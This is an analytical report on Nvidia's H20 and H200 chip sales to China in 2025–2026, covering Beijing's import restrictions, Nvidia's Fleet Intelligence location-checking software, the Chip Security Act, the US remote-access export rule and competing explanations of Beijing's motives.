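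Some of the obstacles to sales came from Washington. In March US officials were considering a cap on the number of chips Chinese buyers could have, and companies struggle to plan data centres when they don't know how many chips they can buy. But three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his licensing staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). By the summer the main obstacle was on the Chinese side.

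That obstacle eased slightly in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had taken their first deliveries. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* specified that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them. Kessler's "very few" chips in July may have been samples, or may have got no farther than Hong Kong, which would explain why the August deliveries also count as the first. In September, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) still described small shipments under tight terms.

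In early November, two people told Reuters that a backlog of about 600,000 H200s was sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Together those chips had about as much computing power as four million H20s, four times the number Nvidia was estimated to have sold in 2024. The complaint about Hong Kong's electricity is easy to believe, because an H200 draws up to 700 watts and running them all at full power would take 420 megawatts, before counting the rest of each server or any cooling.

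Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by then, according to AsiaOne. That was a tenth of the number an American licence reportedly allowed. Beijing was rationing the chip, and because it had never published a ban, it could let some companies have limited numbers without reversing any stated policy.

### Whether officials repeated the backdoor charge

Chinese officials do not appear to have accused the H200 of containing a backdoor. It belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20 and shares its basic security design, so anyone who believed the July 2025 charge should have been at least as worried about the H200. The January customs instruction reportedly came with no explanation, and later that month Beijing approved imports for three of the country's largest internet companies. If officials had found that a foreign government could shut down Hopper chips,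 they would probably not have let Tencent and ByteDance install 10,000 more each.

The H200 limits could still reflect a real security concern. The August 2025 guidance was strictest about government and security work, and a regulator might reasonably accept a risk in a commercial data centre that it would not accept in a ministry. A cap of about 10,000 chips would also limit the damage if someone switched them off. But nobody is known to have made either argument publicly for the H200 limits.

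On 12 November 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought several H200s. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that she was not aware of the case and accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). She did not suggest that the chips were dangerous to the university. Global Times, which is state-run, had mentioned "security concerns" in an April headline about the lack of H200 sales, but it attributed them to an analyst. A month earlier, another analyst in the newspaper had merely called Nvidia's chips "optional".

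### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them. She did not say why it had stopped or whether it would start again.

| Quarter ending | Sales of Hopper chips to China |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s, before the licence requirement |
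| July 2025 | None |
| October 2025 | At most about $50 million of H20s |
| April 2026 | No H200s, according to Lutnick shortly before the quarter ended |
| July 2026 | "Very few" H200s, according to Kessler |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products |

The last figure is large compared with those of the previous year, but Nvidia had also grown a great deal. China's licensed purchases made up about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. In the spring of 2025, the H20 had brought in about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue.

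The $2.4 billion is also consistent with the reported deliveries. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips each, the price per chip would be $24,000, close to the roughly $27,000 that Nvidia was reportedly asking. But at $24,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $14.4 billion, so most of them cannot have been part of that quarter's sales to China. Some may still have belonged to Nvidia or its distributors.

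Kress's factual statement that shipments had stopped matters more than the forecast that came with it. The forecast, for the quarter ending in January 2027, assumes no data-centre processor revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This assumption is just caution, since Nvidia had made the same one in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth of the processors there, almost a third of the amount by which it beat its August forecast. There was no sign by early December that shipments had resumed.

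Any of three developments around the same time might explain the decision. Beijing was refusing most deliveries. On 16 November the US government issued new rules on foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. And Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales for months, had just left the company. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, after he disclosed personal behaviour that the board considered inconsistent with its code of conduct. *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the allegations against him included a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy and brought closer scrutiny of Nvidia's Chinese business.

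Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) concludes that Nvidia chose to stop selling rather than keep testing Washington's patience. This has some support, since Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of the announcement. Its chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, in remarks that Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) carried from Bloomberg. But hundreds of thousands of chips were already stuck in Hong Kong, so Nvidia had little reason to send more, whatever Washington thought. Even if Beijing's refusals did not cause the decision, they had left Nvidia with little to lose by making it.

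### Chinese buyers kept looking for Nvidia chips

The pressure limited Chinese companies' access to the chips much more than it reduced their demand. Reuters' sources for the Hong Kong story said technology firms were still asking for the H200 while Beijing held it back, and the companies that obtained import approval took delivery.

Prices also suggest that Chinese buyers still wanted the H200. A Chinese university's procurement notice of 21 October 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is more than $60,000 per card, over twice what the large internet companies seem to have paid. By late October, the quoted price of an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year. Quoted prices do not show that anyone bought at them, and scarcity would raise prices even if demand stayed the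 same, but prices would not have tripled if buyers had lost interest.

The reporter asked Mao about Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is known for military research and has long been on a US trade blacklist. It may or may not be the university in the procurement notice. If the report is correct, an institution doing the kind of work for which officials had most strongly discouraged the H20 was still buying Nvidia chips more than a year later. Either the guidance did not reach it, or it thought the chips were worth the risk.

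Some buyers obtained chips that American law kept out of China altogether. In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security company, identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. They would fill only four servers and may have belonged to one of China Telecom's customers. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

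Technopolis News claims that the developers of all the top Chinese models seem to have trained them on Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. An export lawyer it cites thought this might have happened in data centres outside China. A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad does not have to import them, so customs inspections and the rules for state-funded data centres would not stop it. It would still rely on American hardware, and would have even less control over who could locate or turn off chips in a foreign data centre.

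## Location checks in American law and Nvidia's sales terms, December 2025 to December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that reports their chips' locations to Nvidia. A year earlier the software had been optional, and Nvidia had promoted it mainly as a way to keep data centres running smoothly.

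### Nvidia's optional monitoring software

Nvidia confirmed to Reuters on 10 December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. It had been demonstrating the feature privately for some months. Four months earlier, the CAC had cited experts who called Nvidia's tracking technology mature, which now looked roughly right. The H20 was still a poor example, because Nvidia said the feature would come first to its newer Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation, while it looked into options for older generations such as Hopper, which includes the H20.

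In its own announcement, Nvidia described a tool for managing large numbers of chips. The customer installs a small program on each server, which collects readings such as power use, temperature, memory traffic and errors. The program sends them to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can see all its chips on one dashboard. An operator with 10,000 chips in three countries could use the dashboard to find overheating chips or check that every server has the same driver.

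Nvidia also promised to publish the agent's source code. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that by May 2026 the company was offering the service as an open-source project. Nvidia was advertising it for viewing a worldwide fleet of chips, monitoring their health and confirming their integrity cryptographically, but not for export compliance.

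The software estimates a chip's location from the server's readings and the delay in its messages, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The American researchers' proposals use the delay in the same way. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the result is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

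To locate a chip that precisely by delay alone, Nvidia would need a reply within about a third of a millisecond, which would require a server close to the data centre and a very direct connection. Even then, the check might not distinguish central Singapore from Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city about 20 kilometres away that also has many data centres. It could easily rule out Shenzhen.

Nvidia said the agent could read information from the chips but could not change their settings or operation. It also repeated that its chips contained no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware. Customers can test the claim about the agent fairly easily, because its code is open source and they can see what it sends. They can learn less from the code about what happens to the data once Nvidia has it. The claim covers only the agent, and Nvidia can still change how a chip behaves through a driver update,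 whether or not the customer runs Fleet Intelligence.

The readings may be sensitive because they could show Nvidia how busy a data centre is, and perhaps when someone starts a long training run, though they do not contain the customer's model or documents. The neocloud installs the agent, but the agent measures the activity of the neocloud's tenants. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, therefore also advised tenants on what they should clarify.

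### Whether the software fits Nvidia's 2025 denial

In his August 2025 post, Reber accepted monitoring software that customers knew about and agreed to, but rejected permanent functions they could not control. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes his claim that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia's December 2025 software met his standard because Nvidia had disclosed it and customers could choose not to use it.

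The November 2026 requirement is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's earlier statements. Nvidia's factual denials still stand, because the software is public and, as Nvidia describes it, cannot stop a chip. But a neocloud can hardly do business without AI chips, and many could realistically refuse Fleet Intelligence only by giving up Nvidia's chips. Reber had excused location features on phones because the owner controls them, but a foreign neocloud will not control Fleet Intelligence in the same way.

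Reber never promised that optional software would stay optional, so the requirement does not make his post false. But the post described the hardware as it was in 2025, and customers could learn little from it about the future. Nvidia later used its sales terms to change customers' obligations, without having to change the chips.

### The Chip Security Act in 2026

While Nvidia was moving towards compulsory location checks, Congress was making the Chip Security Act more flexible. The bill introduced in May 2025 would have directed the Commerce Department to require location verification. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026 called for a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern.

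*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the new definition, which covers mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, and physical measures such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Location verification is one of roughly four options, and the Commerce Department would decide which to use. The department could therefore satisfy the bill with on-site inspections alone, without requiring chips to transmit any data.

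Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, makes a good practical objection to the inspections, which is that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors visit at short notice for this reason. The smuggler in the Malaysian case that CNAS described reportedly exploited a similar weakness. A location check can run every day for very little money, so it would leave a smuggler much less time.

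The committee's version also kept the longer, one-year first deadline from the July 2025 House draft. Rehman blames industry pressure for the longer deadlines but notes that they are maximums, so officials could act sooner.

The Semiconductor Industry Association still objected in March 2026, calling the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible". The objection is unconvincing for country-level checks on Nvidia's newest chips, because Nvidia had confirmed three months earlier that it had built such a check. It may be fair for smaller chipmakers whose products lack a secure key, or for later mechanisms that nobody has designed yet.

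Foster later said that Nvidia had privately told him the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America, which summarised a story in MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster helped to write the bill and had good reason to publicise such a remark, but his account is consistent with what Nvidia had already built, and it further weakens the objection. It does not show that Nvidia supported the bill, since the company could have thought the requirements feasible but bad for sales.

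The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, apparently including the Chip Security Act. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the full House with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Negotiators then had to agree on a single text, and in mid-November Rehman described the Chip Security Act as still under negotiation, with a final text due in December.

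On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed bills to restrict chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that this was the first time he had signalled support. His support matters more than most senators' because his committee is responsible for export controls and can usually keep such measures out of the defence bill. The Chip Security Act was therefore more likely to pass in early December than at any time since its introduction, but it was not yet law.

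### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A location check cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, the chips will pass every check because they are in Malaysia. The Commerce Department tried to address this problem in a separate rule, which it released in mid-November and which took effect on 19 November 2026.

The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. A company that needed a licence to ship a restricted chip to Shanghai could still let a customer there use the same chip in Singapore. BIS has now narrowed that exemption by regulating the supply of chips to data centres that offer such access.

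Press accounts differ on the rule's scope, partly because it contains two controls that are easy to confuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) separates them.

| | Remote-access control | Country control |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre known to provide large amounts of computing power to restricted companies | Sending advanced chips to a country with a high risk of diversion |
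| Where it applies | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Whose headquarters matter | Those of the company using the computing power | Those of the company receiving the chips |
| Main exception | Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies with US headquarters, subject to reporting |

Under the first control, on remote access, a restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A German data centre that rents a large cluster to Alibaba therefore comes under this control, although Germany is not on the list of five countries. A Malaysian company comes under the country control even if it has no Chinese customers. Martin describes the remote-access rules as being about Malaysia and Singapore, which is true of the document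 as a whole but leaves out that the remote-access control applies worldwide.

The remote-access control starts at 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure BIS also used in its 2023 chip thresholds. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. A Chinese start-up could rent 500 H100s without triggering the control, but not 1,000. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together the performance of data centres that work as a unit, so an operator cannot avoid the control by splitting one job between two linked buildings.

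The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre begins serving restricted companies above the limit after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on such rules, thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements can be contested.

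*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a press release from Moolenaar's Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as one that would "block" Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule itself is milder. It requires a licence for larger rentals, with each application considered individually, and does not cover smaller ones. It may still block most large rentals if officials refuse the licences.

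None of the rule's main provisions requires a location check. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them, but the chips don't have to transmit any data. The country control could still encourage location checks, because a Malaysian buyer now has to persuade American officials that its chips will stay in Malaysia, and regular reports from Fleet Intelligence would be useful evidence.

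The decision to act seems to have come from above the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

### Nvidia's requirement of 30 November

Nvidia announced its own measures eleven days after the rule took effect. Besides requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, it promised to implement the rule, keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products were still there, and set up a team to examine the national security risks of its products and customers. It also asked Congress to write the remote-access rule into law. BIS had earlier taken the position that its controls did not cover remote computing, so a statute would make the rule harder to challenge in court.

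Martin writes that Nvidia "plans to require" the software, and Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date. EconoTimes describes the requirement as already in force, which goes further than the announcement. Nvidia does not appear to have said whether neoclouds must install the agent on chips they already own, or what it will do when a chip stops reporting. The second question matters because a smuggler would presumably disconnect a chip before moving it.

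Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence was already monitoring more than 100,000 data-centre chips. These were chips whose owners used the software before Nvidia required anyone to, although some headlines presented the figure as the reach of the new policy. The number is fairly small compared with the H200s waiting in Hong Kong that autumn, which numbered about 600,000.

The requirement covers only neoclouds. It does not apply to American cloud companies, and as announced it leaves out universities, manufacturers and other foreign buyers that run their own chips. Nvidia had good reason to begin with neoclouds, because they buy chips in bulk and rent them to strangers. But a smuggler could avoid the requirement by presenting a shell company as another type of business.

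The way Nvidia sells its chips complicates enforcement. Most go to computer makers, which build them into servers and resell them, so Nvidia may have no direct contract with the neocloud at the end of the chain. But it can apply pressure in other ways. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had earlier relayed a report that cloud companies in the region would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A company that values its partner status, or expects to order more chips next year, will probably comply.

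The American government also sends BIS officers to foreign buyers to confirm that exported goods are where they should be, but it has never had enough officers to visit more than a small share of buyers. Reports from Fleet Intelligence could help officers choose which data centres to visit, if Nvidia shares them. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) presents the requirement as a response to the risk that customers would get around American export restrictions.

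Politics explains the timing of Nvidia's new measures better than technology does, since the software had existed for a year. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, over suspected smuggling to China, and Huang's relationship with one of its former executives had turned the case into a scandal. Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. The company announced the measures a week later, just before he was due to answer questions in Congress.

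### Huang's testimony in December

House lawmakers questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee and admitted that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips.

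Huang said Nvidia could not prevent the smuggling because of its supply chain. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) reports him saying that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' parts and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers. Several companies may have owned a system by the time it goes missing. Cirrone (2026), in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*, also reports that he blamed a supply chain with many tiers.

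This explains well why sales records are not enough, but it is a much weaker reason for being unable to find the chips. A location check works however many companies have handled a chip, as long as the chip is online and running the software. Nvidia had announced such a check three days earlier. The remaining difficulty is getting the software onto the machines of people who want to hide, which Nvidia's requirement does not solve.

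Huang also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers did not send chips to China, and that he did not believe Megaspeed had, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Both statements are compatible with his admission if the smugglers are further down the supply chain than Nvidia's direct customers. But if Nvidia could trust its customers that much, it would have less need to monitor them.

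The senators showed little interest in leaving the matter to Nvidia. Scott asked in his opening statement whether American companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He complained about smuggling and about Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, though location checks would help only with the smuggling.

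### Responses in South-East Asia and the Gulf

International Computer Concepts is an American firm that sells Nvidia systems and runs its Asian business from Malaysia. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the firm would willingly use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get chips. He worried more that the new licences would delay honest customers who had already passed background checks, and that they risked "vilifying an entire region".

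Rudometkin's answer suggests that many buyers will consider location checks worth accepting. A Malaysian data centre with nothing to hide loses little by proving where its chips are and may get a licence faster, though BIS has not publicly promised this. But Rudometkin speaks for a seller based in Illinois, and a local company with Chinese customers might well disagree.

No government in South-East Asia is known to have commented on Nvidia's requirement by early December. Malaysia had taken some responsibility for the problem in July 2025, when it began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. But Malaysian authorities control that permit system, whereas Fleet Intelligence sends information about equipment in Malaysia to an American company.

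Gulf governments do not seem to have responded publicly either, although the requirement also covers neoclouds there. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would ease export controls for the United Arab Emirates, citing the country's status as a major defence partner, and remove it from two groups of countries that face tighter restrictions. One of these, D:4, is among the groups for which the November rule restored licence requirements on advanced chips. Other conditions may still restrict Emirati imports of the chips, but Emirati buyers have less reason than Malaysians to complain about American policy.

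### What Beijing has answered

In July 2026, when members of Congress moved to put the three export-control measures into the defence bill, Beijing denounced American chip restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This complaint was about trade, whereas in 2025 the CAC had cited the American tracking proposals as a danger to Chinese users' security. By then, the bill containing those proposals was much closer to becoming law than it had been in 2025.

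In November, four days before BIS released its rule, Mao made a similar complaint, accusing Washington of overstretching national security. Chinese officials are not known to have commented on Fleet Intelligence by early December, even though Nvidia had just required some customers to accept the kind of location check that the CAC had warned about.

They had had less than a week to respond, and might choose not to for practical reasons. Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China, and the H20s already there will not report to Fleet Intelligence unless their owners install it. The Chinese companies most likely to notice the requirement are those that rent chips abroad, and a public protest on their behalf would draw attention to those rentals, which Washington was trying to shut down.

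## Explanations of Beijing's motives

The lessons of the H20 episode for tracking functions in chips depend on why Beijing made its accusation. If officials feared that Washington could track or disable the chip, Nvidia lost the Chinese market partly because of American proposals for location checks, and other countries might react similarly. If officials mainly wanted companies to buy from Huawei, they would probably have found another complaint about the H20 even if Congress had never discussed location checks.

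Analysts have offered four main explanations: fear that the chips could be tracked or shut down, support for Chinese chipmakers, leverage in trade talks, and anger at American officials' remarks. The date of the summons is little help in judging which of these motivated Beijing, because so much happened in the 16 days before it.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, says Washington wants Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology |
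| 17 July | China's commerce minister welcomes Huang in Beijing |
| 18 July | China's commerce ministry says Washington approved the H20 on its own initiative |
| 21 July | The Ministry of State Security warns of backdoors in foreign chips |
| 23 July | The White House endorses location verification |
| 28–29 July | American and Chinese trade negotiators meet in Stockholm |
| 31 July | The CAC summons Nvidia |
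| 10 August | Yuyuan Tantian calls the H20 unsafe |
| 11 August | Trump extends the tariff truce with China by 90 days |

### Fear of tracking or shutdown

Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, heard from sources close to the CAC that officials worried the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely. The officials wanted to use the meeting to warn Nvidia and other American chip firms. Chen also told Bloomberg that the summons was a warning about future products and did not mean the government had found a flaw in the H20, according to OODA Loop's *China Draws Red Lines on US Chip Tracking With Nvidia Meeting*.

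People outside the government voiced similar fears. One Chinese commentator, cited in Sana Hashmi's ThePrint article *China doesn’t trust Nvidia chips*, compared the H20 to a lock whose seller keeps the master key. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that relying on American technology was strategically dangerous.

Chinese officials seem to have taken few of the steps that would be expected if they thought the H20 itself was dangerous. No formal review or finding has become public, and the reported order to remove foreign chips covered only unfinished data centres with state funding. Nobody has reported that officials told Tencent or ByteDance to disconnect their H20s, and both companies later received permission to import the similar H200.

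Fear about future chips fits the events of 2025 better than fear about chips already in use. An official worried about future chips might leave installed ones alone, warn the manufacturer and discourage new purchases, which is roughly what the CAC did. Geopolitechs considered American plans for location checks the regulator's key reason for acting. This worry would also explain why Chinese state-backed organisations had openly used H20s for some time, since Congress had only recently begun to consider compulsory checks.

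Officials who feared tracking should have become more alarmed as the American plans for it advanced, but Beijing is not known to have complained about Nvidia's location software. Chinese officials may have thought the software did not concern them, because it came first to Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not sell to China. Still, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia in 2025 over proposals that were much further from being carried out.

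Chinese officials also had reason to fear dependence on Nvidia even if its chips contained no hidden functions. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's review of Chinese commentary, treats Washington's sudden halt to H20 exports in April 2025 as the clearest proof of how quickly access to American chips can disappear. It cites a December 2025 article in the state newspaper Economic Daily, which argued that temporarily loosening the controls could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had destroyed.

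A company planning its data centres for the next five years might reasonably worry more about an export ban than a kill switch, because Washington had already imposed a ban. A ban stops only new deliveries, though, while a kill switch could stop chips that are already running.

### Support for Chinese chipmakers

Shortly before the summons, *Back to the Future*, a paper by the research firm Rhodium Group, described how Beijing might push companies towards Chinese chips. It mentioned that the CAC could use cybersecurity and data-security measures to restrict foreign technology. It also pointed to energy-efficiency rules that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, had introduced in 2024. The rules technically barred new H20 installations, even if nobody enforced them.

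Beijing therefore already had grounds to refuse the H20 a year before the CAC mentioned backdoors. The rules may also explain why Yuyuan Tantian complained that the chip was not environmentally friendly. Rhodium Group named the CAC's powers before the regulator used them, so its analysis deserves somewhat more weight than most other explanations, which came afterwards.

Chinese analysts said the accusation could help domestic chipmakers. Xiang told Ma that security concerns "will accelerate the adoption of Chinese chips". Pan thought Huawei's Ascend chips might rival the H20 technically but lacked the broad software support of Nvidia's CUDA. If customers switched to Chinese chips over security fears, he said, developers might work on software that lets existing programs run on those chips. Neither man said this was the government's purpose, though Pan advises the industry ministry.

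If helping Chinese chipmakers was the main aim, one would expect officials to have pressed buyers harder as domestic supply grew and less when chips ran short. Domestic supply was small in the summer of 2025. Rhodium Group reported an internal US government estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Other estimates were 700,000 or more because they included processors that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million H20s early in the year, so even 700,000 Ascends would have replaced only about half of them, chip for chip.

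The Chinese chips were also worse, at least according to a letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which said that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could currently make. The committee was arguing against H20 sales and had reason to stress the chip's strengths, but a Reuters column, republished by The Daily Star as *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*, also said that Chinese chips had a long way to go.

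Officials discouraged purchases of the H20 before Chinese companies could replace it, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. They may have wanted to create demand for Chinese chips before there was enough supply, since chipmakers and software developers invest more when they expect customers. TweakTown's *China pushing to ban foreign chips from being used for AI inference* reported that a full ban would have to wait because of the shortage, which Beijing hoped new production lines would ease in 2026.

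Industrial policy explains the H200 decisions of 2026 much better than fear of a backdoor does. Beijing turned away the H20, which was useful mainly for inference, where Chinese chips could compete. It admitted limited numbers of the more powerful H200, which was also good for training, where Chinese chips were weaker. In July 2026, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported analysts' view that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* (Liu) also linked the purchases to a shortage of AI chips. Fear of a backdoor would not explain this choice, because a manufacturer can hide one in a training chip as easily as in an inference chip.

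Beijing also kept H200 imports far below demand. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by late January 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, and the first approvals covered about 400,000, at most a fifth of the orders. Wang and Delach add that officials considered requiring companies to buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order. This would guarantee sales for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers but would not make the H200 any safer. Beijing was also subsidizing its chipmakers with as much as $70 billion.

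Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* that Chinese companies were moving more of their spending to domestic suppliers by July 2026. They still needed Nvidia, however. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that Nvidia's chips still made advanced AI work faster and easier but were "no longer the only path". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, thought Beijing wanted to remove Nvidia from the Chinese market eventually but needed its chips for now, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*.

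### Leverage in the trade talks

The CAC summoned Nvidia two days after trade talks in Stockholm ended without a final agreement. China's lead negotiator said the two sides would work on extending a deadline for new tariffs, but the American side said Trump still had to approve the extension (Butler, 2025). Chinese officials were therefore waiting for Trump's answer when the CAC accused Nvidia, one of America's most valuable companies.

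Bloomberg's analysts thought one purpose of the summons was to get Huang to argue against the tracking plans in Washington, according to OODA Loop. Huang had met Trump on 10 July, four days before Nvidia announced that it could apply to sell the H20 again. Five days after the summons, Nvidia published a long argument against kill switches, though it had also opposed tracking requirements for its own commercial reasons.

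Beijing wanted looser US controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, more than it wanted the H20. The Financial Times reported on 10 August that Chinese officials had asked Washington to relax these controls. Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025) says they hoped for this before a possible summit between Trump and Xi. Vice-Premier He Lifeng's negotiating team had raised the controls in some of the year's three rounds of talks, according to UNN's *China wants the US to ease export controls on chips* (2025). The United States had banned exports of this memory to China in 2024 to hold back Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Beijing was using the talks to help its own chip industry, so it is hard to separate leverage from industrial policy as motives.

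The commerce ministry's statement of 18 July may also have been a negotiating move. Lutnick had told Reuters that the H20 was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate in June there would be no such exchange. The ministry replied that Washington had approved the chip on its own initiative, according to Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). If China had not asked for the H20, it owed nothing in return and could reject the chip without giving up a concession it had won.

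The timing of the accusations is fairly weak evidence of a link to the trade talks, because almost any Chinese move that summer would have come close to a meeting or a deadline. Negotiators met in Geneva in May, London in June and Stockholm in July, and the tariff truce was due to end on 12 August. Washington had also reportedly frozen new export controls to help the talks before the CAC acted.

If Beijing was using the restrictions to bargain, it might have relaxed them after getting something in return. On 11 August Trump extended the truce to 10 November (ICAS, 2025), but the CAC tightened its guidance in September. Analysts quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China’s US Chip Probes, Curbs Seen as More Than Just Trade Negotiation* (2025) thought the September restrictions might give Beijing more leverage, but warned Washington against assuming that they were only a tactic, because China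 might also be trying harder to reduce its dependence on American chips.

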